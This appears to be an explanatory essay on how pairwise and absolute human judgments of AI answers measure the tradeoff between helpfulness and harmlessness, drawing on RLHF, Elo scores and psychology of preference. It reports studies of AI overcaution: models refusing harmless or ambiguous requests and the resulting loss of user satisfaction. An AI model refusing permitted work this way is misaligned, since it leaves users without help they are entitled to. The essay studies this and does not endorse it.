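# Pairwise and Absolute Human Judgments in Measuring the Tradeoff between Helpfulness and Harmlessness

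## Two ways of asking people about AI answers

Developers use people's judgments of chatbot answers to train and compare models. They collect these judgments in two formats. In a pairwise judgment, a person chooses between two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the option to call a tie or indicate how strong the preference is. In an absolute judgment, a person rates or labels one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or safe/unsafe. Developers use both formats to study the tradeoff between helpfulness (how well an answer serves what the user wants or needs) and harmlessness (how far it avoids enabling or causing harm). The two formats can produce different estimates of how much helpfulness a model loses by avoiding harm.

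### What developers do with the judgments

The best-known training method that uses such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers and adjust it toward the ones with high scores. RLHF uses human preferences because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one.

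Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. Developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings they collect as extra information. Both can be recorded as a single digit. In his examples, a 4 on the rating scale means that an answer is correct, clear and useful, while a 4 on the preference scale means that answer B is somewhat better than answer A, though both answers may be wrong. AI models now supply some of the feedback that once came only from people, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

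To compare finished models, evaluators show raters answers from two of them and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose one model's answer. A formula can turn many such choices into Elo scores, which place all the models on one scale. Evaluators summarize absolute judgments as a mean rating or as the share of answers above a safety threshold. An answer rated below the threshold counts as unacceptable, regardless of how it compares with other answers.

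Plotting models by helpfulness and harmlessness gives a tradeoff curve, which people read as showing how much of one quality is lost as the other improves. Two studies from the AI company Anthropic did much to establish this practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) started with separate sets of about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two qualities conflicted in the data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then plotted harmlessness against helpfulness at successive stages of training, using Elo scores calculated from crowdworkers' choices.

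Users' behavior also shows a downside of caution. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched chat logs for near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Thirteen combinations of model and chat log allowed a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

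### One question, three answers

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult can take in a day, and how much is dangerous. The person may have a toothache or may be thinking of self-harm, and nothing in the question settles which. Three models reply:

- The refusal is one sentence: the model cannot help with questions about medication doses.
- The bounded answer gives the daily maximum on the label, lists people who should take less, warns that an overdose can damage the liver before the person feels ill, and points to a poison-control line.
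- The full answer gives the label maximum too, but goes on to toxic amounts by body weight and the course of the poisoning.

A rater may be asked any of four questions about these answers. Three are pairwise, so the rater sees the prompt with two answers and picks one. The fourth asks for a score of 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe). The last column of the table gives the judgments of one imaginary but reasonable rater.

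| Question | What the rater judges | What the rater records | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | Two answers | A choice | Full beats bounded; both beat the refusal |
| Which is less harmful? | Two answers | A choice | The refusal beats bounded; both beat full |
| Which is better overall? | Two answers | A choice | Bounded beats full; both beat the refusal |
| How safe is this answer? | One answer | A number, 0 to 3 | Refusal 3, bounded 3, full 1 |

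The refusal contains nothing to use or misuse, so it does well when people are asked about harm and badly when they are asked about help.

Real raters behave in much this way. In the first Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues concluded that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score on prompts that tried to provoke harm. Refusals do much worse on a question closer to "which is better overall". *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors pick the answer they prefer. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% against ordinary answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, which is less than half because Arena allows ties. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was plainly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content.

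Refusals also score poorly when people rate the helpfulness of one answer at a time. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate single answers on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions. Flat refusals came out worst and full compliance best, even when participants played someone with a malicious purpose. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail, lowered ratings on the positive scales less than half as much as a flat refusal did. It is vaguer than the bounded answer about acetaminophen, which contains a usable number, but both fall between refusal and full compliance. Pasch's voters and Zheng's participants both marked refusals down despite working in different formats, so a refusal's rating depends heavily on which quality the rater has in mind.

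### Format, criterion and instruction

Studies that seem to compare pairwise with absolute judgments often change other things too, so we need to distinguish format, criterion, and instruction. The format is whether the rater chooses between two answers or rates one. The criterion is the quality being judged: helpfulness, harmlessness, or the answer overall. The instruction is anything else researchers tell raters about how to judge, such as whether to penalize evasive answers.

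Any criterion can be used with any format. A rater could score the helpfulness of the refusal from 1 to 4, or choose the safer of two answers. In the table, "How safe is this answer?" differs from "Which is more helpful?" in both format and criterion, so a disagreement between those two rows could not be attributed to format. It differs from "Which is less harmful?" only in format, provided that the rater takes "safe" and "not harmful" to mean the same thing. Raters may not, because researchers define the words differently or leave them open. In the first Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit.

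How often raters agree can depend on the criterion, even when they are judging the same kind of material. *Safe RLHF* (2023) studied training with separate signals for helpfulness and safety. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when they had to combine both into one preference. A rater who must weigh a useful dose against a possible overdose has more ways to disagree with a colleague than one who only has to pick the more useful answer.

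The instructions given to raters also affect the results. For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless. In the acetaminophen case, a rater who considers both the refusal and the bounded answer harmless would now pick the bounded one. The earlier study, which was also pairwise, did not include this instruction and found a much larger harmlessness gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the new instruction, which puts a model that often refuses at a disadvantage. However, they had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers, which may have contributed to the change.

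In the same paper, the helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness score in the comparisons declined late in training, while on an absolute scale of harmfulness from 0 to 4 the same model grew steadily less harmful. This difference may not be due to the format, because the criterion and the instructions also differed. The people who gave the absolute ratings each talked with a single model, tried to bait it into saying something harmful, and at the end rated their own success. Bai and colleagues then trained a language model to predict those ratings and applied it to answers on 64 hand-picked prompts. They attribute the decline in the comparisons to the instructions, because the model was probably becoming more evasive and the crowdworkers making comparisons had been told to mark evasion down.

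*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent evaluation, with questions similar to the four in the table. It tested a training method at OpenAI that rewards the most helpful answer the safety policy permits, instead of teaching the model simply to comply or refuse. Human reviewers saw two answers to each prompt, one from a model trained this way and one from a refusal-trained model. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful answer and the one with the better overall balance. In the controlled comparison, 90% of the new model's answers counted as safe (a rating of 2 or 3), against 87% for the refusal-trained model. Reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

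The three-point gap in safety and the 23-point gap in helpfulness cannot be compared directly. The safety figures are shares of ratings above a threshold, while the helpfulness figures are shares of choices, and the reviewers never had to say which answer was safer. The gain may well be small in safety and large in helpfulness, but some of the contrast could come from the criterion and some from the format, and there is no way to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

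One dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), uses both formats to judge harm. Each answer was first labeled safe or unsafe, and a safe answer had to be free of risk in all 19 categories of harm. Annotators then compared pairs of answers on harmlessness and, separately, on helpfulness. The answers still had their safety labels at that stage, so the comparisons were not independent of the labels.

### When format alone makes the difference

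The question is when switching between pairwise and absolute judgments is enough by itself to change which model looks safer, or how much helpfulness seems to be lost for safety. A clean test would vary only the judgment format and keep the same prompts and answers, comparable raters, one definition of harm and one instruction about evasive answers.

An example shows that both kinds of change are possible. Suppose the imaginary rater from the table judges two models on a hundred questions like the one about acetaminophen. Model A refuses ninety of them and answers ten in full, while Model B always gives a bounded answer. Asked which answer is less harmful, the rater picks A's refusal ninety times and B's bounded answer ten times, so A has a 90% win rate on harmlessness. When the rater scores the answers one by one, all of B's get a 3, while A gets ninety 3s and ten 1s. B's mean is 3.0 and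 A's is 2.8, and ten of A's answers fall below the safety threshold. Model A therefore looks safer than Model B in the comparisons but less safe in the scores, even though the rater's opinion of each answer does not change.

The reversal happens because each format discards information. A plain choice records which answer is safer but not by how much, so ten dangerous answers count no more than ten answers that lose by a trivial margin. The four-point scale misses any difference between two answers that both deserve a 3, as in ninety of the hundred questions here. Letting raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, or giving them a finer scale, could bring the two results closer.

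The apparent tradeoff between helpfulness and safety can shift in the same way without any reversal. If Model A is replaced with a Model C that refuses all hundred questions, C beats B on harmlessness every time and loses on helpfulness every time. A tradeoff curve drawn from these choices therefore shows a large loss of helpfulness in exchange for more safety. By the safety ratings, however, B and C tie at 3.0, so C's refusals make it no safer than B.

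All of this assumes that people judge an answer the same way whether or not they see another one beside it. The bounded answer might earn a 3 alone and a 2 next to a refusal, because the refusal draws attention to the figure it leaves out. It might also look safer next to the full answer. Yuan's reviewers gave each answer an absolute safety rating, but they had both answers on the screen, so the other answer may have influenced each rating.

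## What numbers comparisons and ratings can yield

Turning choices or ratings into a score requires assumptions about how people judge. Psychologists and statisticians developed the main methods between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly for things like handwriting samples, lifted weights and food. The same methods now produce AI models' Elo scores and mean safety ratings, and the assumptions behind them determine which conclusions the results can support.

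### Distances from inconsistent choices

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are. He supposed that each look at a sample produces a momentary impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a typical value. The typical value is the sample's position on the scale. The standard deviation of the impressions, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is the sample's noise. On each occasion the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression. A sample that is far better, relative to the noise, wins almost every time, and two samples of nearly equal quality each win about half the time. The share of wins therefore indicates the distance between them:

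S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are their noise, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. A table of the normal curve gives z for each share of wins: 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 1.28 for 90%.

If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than equations. Thurstone set out five cases that simplify the problem. If all pairs share a single r, one person has to compare at least five items, which give ten equations (one per pair) and nine unknowns. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that all items are equally noisy and r is zero. The distance between two items is then 1.41 × z, in units of one item's noise.

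Setting r to zero, as in the earlier example of Models A and B, assumes that neither item affects how the rater sees the other. Thurstone described two ways this assumption can fail. A rater in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual, which makes r positive. An unusually fine sample can also make its neighbor look worse, which makes r negative, and the formula then exaggerates the distance between them. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, and strong for weights and shades of gray.

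Strictly speaking, Thurstone's law also applies only to one person who judges each pair many times, but AI developers usually have many people judge each pair once. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group like a single person unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Refusals could plausibly cause such a split, since some raters may see them as responsible and others as insulting.

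Pooling comparisons from judges who disagree can hide their preferences. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives an example in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge picked the first diet once, and the second judge picked it seven times. Although both judges had preferences, pooling their choices gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference.

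### From win rates to Elo scores

Most evaluations of AI models use the Bradley-Terry model instead of Thurstone's. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, though Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with an earlier version, from 1929, for chess. It gives each item a positive worth, w, and sets the chance that A beats B at w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Only the ratio of the two worths matters, so doubling all of them changes nothing. If we let s be the natural logarithm of an item's worth, the ratio becomes a difference:

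P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

This is the same as Thurstone's Case V, except that it uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. Bradley analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product in which no one compared the third with the fourth. The fitted worths of these two versions were 0.229 and 0.143, so the third should beat the fourth about 62% of the time. This works because tasters compared both versions with the other two. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data are not enough to place all the items on one scale.

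Such predictions depend on the choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed value and people choose it in proportion to that value. For pairs, this leads to a product rule. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, testing the full axiom requires choices from every possible set of options. Evaluators can test the product rule with pairs alone. Real choices can violate the rule, most obviously when they form cycles.

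Elo scores are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns a gap of D points into a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). This matches the Bradley-Terry formula when 10^(D/400) = e^d, so D = 400 × d / ln 10, or about 174 × d. Since d is the logarithm of the odds of winning, we can also calculate the gap directly from a win rate p:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

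A 60% win rate corresponds to an Elo difference of 70 points, 64% to 100 points, 75% to 191 and 90% to 382. The constants 10 and 400 in the Elo formula are conventions, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. We can't tell how harmful a model is from an Elo score of 1,200 on harmlessness until we know the scores of the models it competed with.

### Why comparisons cannot fix a safety threshold

For a reward model, which scores answers to many different prompts, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that raters prefer y to another answer, y′, depends only on r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Now choose any number c(x) for each prompt and add it to the scores of all the answers to that prompt. The new difference is

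[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice between them, because the number cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Collecting more of these comparisons can't show which set of scores is right, since the old and new scores would fit them equally well. This is true of any model in which choices depend only on differences between scores, including Thurstone's.

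Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that training on comparisons does not establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Developers have to settle that by convention. The training method in *A-IPO* (2025), which takes account of the user's intent, does this by setting a baseline for each combination of prompt and intent.

The acetaminophen question shows why this matters for safety. Suppose answers scoring above 0 are acceptable, and the bounded answer scores 1 and the full answer −1. Then only the bounded answer is acceptable. If we add 3 to both scores, they become 4 and 2, and both answers are acceptable. If we subtract 3 instead, they become −2 and −4, and neither is acceptable. The gap is 2 in all three cases, so raters choose the bounded answer 88% of the time in each, and we cannot tell from their choices which case we are in.

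A developer can pick a cutoff for a reward model's scores, but the comparisons used to train it do not determine which side of the cutoff the answers to a given prompt should fall on. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a practical problem because it makes a trustworthy acceptance threshold hard to set. The paper adds labels of good, normal or bad to the preference data and trains the reward model to place each answer in the matching part of a rating scale. The labels changed the average score on four reward-model benchmarks by less than one point for every model size. This is unsurprising if the benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, because it can do that without a correct threshold.

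Evaluators can also add absolute information to comparisons, either by giving raters a "both are unsafe" button or by including a reference answer that experts have already judged to be barely acceptable. Any answer that raters consider safer than the reference would also count as acceptable. Both methods still require someone to make an absolute judgment.

### A model that wins more often and fails more often

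Combining results from many prompts does not recover the missing information. Suppose model A gives an unsafe answer on 2% of prompts, and model B never does. Raters always choose B on those prompts. On the other 98%, both answers are safe, and raters choose A 60% of the time. Model A's overall win rate is

0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 0% = 58.8%

This puts A about 62 Elo points ahead, even though it is the only one of the two that ever gives an unsafe answer.

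The failures reduce A's lead only slightly. Without them, A would win 60% of comparisons and lead by 70 points, about 9 more than it does now. If A were unsafe on 10% of prompts, it would still win 54% of comparisons. It would lose its lead only if it failed on more than one prompt in six.

The 58.8% win rate correctly shows which model's answers people choose more often. As in the earlier example, though, a dangerous answer lowers the win rate no more than a narrow loss does. A model that is never unsafe but a little less appealing could have the same win rate, so we can't use it to tell the two apart. (An impossibility theorem about training on ordinal feedback is related.) Even if raters marked the strength of each preference, someone would still have to decide how many mild preferences are worth one severe failure.

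If raters instead accurately labeled each answer safe or unsafe, the failure rates would be 2% for A and 0% for B. Evaluators would still need enough prompts to see the difference. In a random sample of 100 prompts, there is a 13% chance that A gives no unsafe answers. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

### How ratings locate an answer

A rating can place an answer relative to a threshold because the rater compares the answer with a standard instead of another answer. In the usual model, which extends Thurstone's idea, a rater's impression of an answer equals its quality plus noise. The rater's cut-points divide the range of impressions into intervals, one for each rating. The scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) has three cut-points. An impression below the first gets a 0, one between the first and second gets a 1, and so on.

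Let q(i) be the quality of answer i, and let t(j, k) be the cut-point that an impression must pass for rater j to give a rating of k or higher. Then

P(rater j gives answer i at least k) = F(q(i) − t(j, k))

where F is the logistic or normal curve. If ratings of 2 and 3 count as safe, then t(j, 2) is rater j's safety threshold.

Raters can have different cut-points. Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.5, a lenient rater's safety threshold is 0, and a strict rater's is 1. With the logistic curve, the lenient rater calls the answer safe 62% of the time and the strict rater 38% of the time. They agree on how dangerous the answer is but disagree on how much danger is acceptable.

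Pairwise judgments avoid this problem. A rater who only has to pick the safer of two answers never uses a cut-point, so under this model the strict and lenient raters choose in the same way. Comparisons are therefore better when raters differ in strictness and the goal is to rank answers, but they contain no information about where any rater's cut-point is.

Ratings do not have a natural zero either, since adding 10 to the quality of every answer and to every cut-point would leave them all unchanged. But they can determine the distance between an answer's quality and a cut-point. If we add c(x) only to the quality of the answers to one prompt, as in the earlier proof, those answers should get higher ratings. The ratings would stay the same only if the rater moved the cut-points for that prompt by the same amount.

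A rater who thinks medical questions deserve more leeway may call an answer about acetaminophen safe but give a lower rating to an equally dangerous answer about fireworks. The labels would still show which answers this rater finds unacceptable, but they would not put the two answers on a common scale of danger. Evaluators try to prevent this with scale anchoring, which means using written descriptions or example answers to fix what the points on the scale stand for.

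People use rating scales differently, so evaluators need some of the raters to judge the same answers. If every rater sees a different set, a low average could mean that the answers were poor or that the rater was strict. When several raters score the same answers, a statistical model can estimate how strict each rater is and adjust for it.

### When averages of ratings mislead

Evaluators often report the mean of their ratings. Whether this is justified depends on what the numbers on the scale represent. Stevens (1946) tried to settle that question in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by sorting scales into four types, according to how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. The examples in the last column apply his types to judgments of AI answers.

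| Type of scale | Changes that lose no information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any exchange of labels | Category of harm |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Safety rating from 0 to 3 |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero | Elo score, if the Bradley-Terry model holds |
| Ratio | A new unit | Number of unsafe answers |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes the rule Stevens drew from this, which is to use only statistics that do not depend on which of the equally legitimate sets of numbers we choose. The mean of an ordinal scale does depend on that choice, so the rule excludes it.

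Suppose two models each answer two questions, and raters score the answers 1 (unsafe), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (fully safe). The first model gets 2 and 2, and the second gets 1 and 3, so both have a mean of 2. But the numbers only represent the order of the ratings, so we could just as well write 4 for "fully safe", which would raise the second model's mean to 2.5. If we instead keep the 3 and write 0 for "unsafe", its mean falls to 1.5. Which model has the higher mean therefore depends on the numbers we choose, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

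The tie also hides the fact that half of the second model's answers are unsafe, while none of the first model's are. The share of answers above a safety threshold avoids this weakness because it depends only on which category each answer falls into, but it treats an answer that barely passes the same as one that passes easily.

In the threshold model, a rater's cut-points need not be evenly spaced, so the spacing between the numbers might need adjusting. The step from 1 to 2 may cover a large difference in danger, and the step from 2 to 3 a small one. Stevens wrote that means and standard deviations on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but since they often led to useful results, he did not want to ban them. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scale categories as rules for choosing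 statistics, and argue that people who do so ignore long-standing criticisms and later advances in data analysis.

Two models can sometimes be compared without taking a side. If one model has at least as large a share of answers at or above every point on the scale as the other, its mean will be at least as high under any numbering that preserves the order of the points. In the earlier example, Model B received a 3 for every answer, while Model A received ninety 3s and ten 1s, so B has the higher mean under any such numbering. This check can't rank a model rated 2 and 2 against one rated 1 and 3, because the first has more answers at or above 2 and the second has more at 3. Which mean is higher then depends on how much worse the evaluator considers "unsafe" than "acceptable", and the evaluator should justify that choice openly.

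### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

Elo scores belong in the table's interval row only if the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what the scores mean when the model does not hold. They start with the actual probabilities that people prefer one answer to another and ask when scores can reproduce them all.

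Comparisons can yield a score for each answer when the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by pairing the output of a "good" generator with the output of a "bad" one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing it to the bad generator's. This score reflects how the developer built the dataset, so it may not match what people would think of the answer.

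When no set of scores fits exactly, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard method minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the real choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the scores depend on which answers the evaluator chose to compare as well as on what people prefer.

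The effect can be large. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. These choices violate the product rule, which would put A over C at 94%, even though they do not form a cycle. The table shows the Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these preferences in three cases that differ only in how often raters compare A with C. In each case, they compare A with B as often as B with C.

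| How often raters compare A with C, relative to each other pair | A's fitted lead over C | Predicted share choosing A over C |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 417 Elo points | 92% |
| Equally often | 200 Elo points | 76% |
| Ten times as often | 88 Elo points | 62% |

Raters prefer A to C 60% of the time in every row, which on its own would mean a lead of 70 points. All three fits rank the models correctly, but A's lead is nearly five times as large in the first row as in the last.

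How often this happens with AI answers is an empirical question. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer products, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more items often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced the comparisons they appeared in. A refusal compared with substantive answers could easily be such an item. The choice of pairs can cause problems even when the model is correct. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates can become unstable when comparisons are few or connect the items poorly.

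### Why the slope of a tradeoff curve is not an exchange rate

The slope of a tradeoff curve like the one in *Constitutional AI* may not be a reliable rate of exchange between helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a model that gains 200 Elo points of harmlessness and loses 100 of helpfulness seems to have gained two points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness it lost.

A price of two dollars per euro makes sense, even though the units differ, because a dollar and a euro each keep their value from one purchase to the next. The size of an Elo point, however, changes with how noisy the raters' choices are. Yellott shows that the amount of noise in Thurstone's Case V cannot be determined from choices alone. Doubling both the noise and the distances between items leaves every choice probability the same, so the noise serves as the unit of length in Case V. The same is true of Bradley-Terry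 scores.

Suppose a safer model beats an older one on harmlessness 90% of the time, and loses 100 Elo points of helpfulness. Its harmlessness lead is 382 points, so it gains 3.8 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness it loses. Now suppose less careful raters judge the same answers on harmlessness, and their choices are twice as noisy. The safer model wins 75% of the time, its lead falls to 191 points, and the apparent gain halves to 1.9 points for each point lost, although neither model has changed. Vaguer instructions or a different group of raters could also make judgments noisier on one axis and not the other.

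The unit can also vary along a single axis. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example of three specimens, A, B and C, each noisier than the one before. People prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B 71% of the time. The gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, but the extra noise makes it equally hard to see, so we would wrongly conclude that the gaps were equal if we ignored the differences in noise. Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both assume that all specimens are equally noisy. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later proposed a criterion for when to drop this assumption. A long AI reply to an ambiguous request may well be noisier than a one-sentence refusal.

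The pool of models also affects the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, adding a model to the pool would not change the expected gap between two existing ones. When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the gap depends on which comparisons the evaluator made, as it did for A and C. A developer who compares many models on helpfulness and only a few on harmlessness may get a different slope from one who does the reverse. The prompts matter too, since raters can see differences in harmlessness more easily on prompts that invite harmful answers.

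Elo gives helpfulness and harmlessness a common unit, because a 100-point lead always means winning 64% of comparisons. That unit measures how consistently raters favor one answer over another, not how much the difference matters. Raters might favor a slightly safer answer 90% of the time because it includes an extra warning, but favor an answer that avoids a subtle, potentially fatal dosing error only 60% of the time. The first difference would be worth 382 points and the second 70.

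Some conclusions do not depend on the units. If a model scores higher on both axes, raters prefer it on both qualities, at least when the scores match the underlying choices. The direction of the slope also shows whether one quality fell as the other rose. Slopes at different parts of the same curve can be compared too. If the slope is twice as steep late in training as early on, changing the unit of either axis would not change that ratio, provided that the noise stayed constant throughout.

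Measuring an exchange rate requires units with a fixed meaning. An evaluator could plot how many harmless requests per thousand a model refuses against how many unsafe answers it gives to a fixed set of harmful requests. The slope would show how many extra refusals accompany each unsafe answer avoided, for those prompts and that definition of unsafe. Someone would still have to weigh the two kinds of failure against each other to decide whether the trade was worth making.

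## Why people weigh qualities differently side by side and one at a time

The models in the previous section assume that, apart from noise, a rater perceives an answer's quality the same way in both formats. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since around 1970. In many experiments, people favored one option when they chose between two, and the other when they priced or rated each separately. The usual explanation is that every option has several qualities, and the task changes how much each one counts.

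These experiments used gambles, job candidates, consumer goods and lawsuits, so they can only suggest predictions about AI answers. They also help to separate two changes that usually happen together. A rater who switches from pairwise to absolute judgments sees one answer instead of two and gives a number instead of a choice. Either change alone could affect the result.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

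Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was likely to win a small amount, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was less likely to win but had a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

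The prices often contradicted the choices. Of the students, 73% put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which all the reversals came from careless responses, but it did not fit the data.

Reversals were less common when people named the most they would pay for a bet, but 46 of 66 participants still made more of the predicted reversals than of the opposite kind. When 14 people played for real money, 11 made the predicted reversal at least some of the time. One of them said his view of a long shot changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

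One explanation is that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and then adjust too little for the odds. People who choose between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the betting experiments as a contrast between choices and ratings when they argue that annotators often construct preferences on the spot. However, the participants named prices instead of giving ratings. In earlier research by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people's ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the odds, as their choices did. The betting experiments therefore show that the kind of response can change which option people favor, but they give little reason to expect that choices and 1-to-5 ratings of AI answers will differ.

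Whether people see options together or separately may affect their preferences more than whether they choose or price them. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people either chose or priced gambles, which they saw together or separately. They favored the riskier gambles when they saw them separately, even when choosing, and the less risky ones when they saw them together.

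### Giving more weight to the more important quality

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), compared choice with a task called matching. One of their problems involved two candidates for a job as a production engineer:

| Candidate | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 76 |
| B | 78 | 91 |

Most people who chose between the candidates picked A. Other participants saw the same table with one score missing, and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their numbers typically implied that they preferred B. For example, anyone who thought B needed only 85 in human relations to equal A should prefer B, whose actual score was 91.

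Tversky and colleagues explained this with the prominence effect, in which people give the more important quality more weight when choosing than when matching. Technical skill presumably matters most in an engineer. People can choose by picking the candidate who is better on the most important quality, but to match candidates they have to work out how much of one quality makes up for a given amount of the other.

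Suppose a rater considers safety more important than helpfulness. The prominence effect predicts that this rater will favor the bounded answer about acetaminophen over the full one more often when choosing between them than when asked how much extra information would justify the extra danger. The rater's choices would then suggest a greater willingness to give up helpfulness for safety than the rater's explicit tradeoffs do. For a rater who considers helpfulness more important, the effect predicts the opposite.

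AI developers rarely use matching, so the effect on ratings is more relevant. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that the prominence effect was weaker in ratings than in choices, but stronger than in matching. When people judged how strongly they preferred one option, the results were like those of choices. Switching from choices to ratings should therefore reduce the effect without removing it, and letting raters mark the strength of a preference should do little to reduce it.

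Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) proposed that people combine the same information by different rules when they give different kinds of response, rather than changing the weights. Choices may also depend on how easily qualities can be compared, not only on how important they are. In a 1997 experiment by Nowlis and Simonson, people saw several products at once and either chose one or rated how likely they were to buy each. People favored cheaper products when choosing, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, and better-known brands when rating, such as a $179 Panasonic. The researchers' explanation was that people can compare prices directly, while a brand name means something on its own. By the same logic, choices between AI answers could depend heavily on features that are easy to compare, such as length or the number of warnings.

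### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked for the same kind of response throughout and changed only whether people saw the options together or one at a time. In one experiment, 116 students said how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary offered more. The difference between the single-dictionary groups was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

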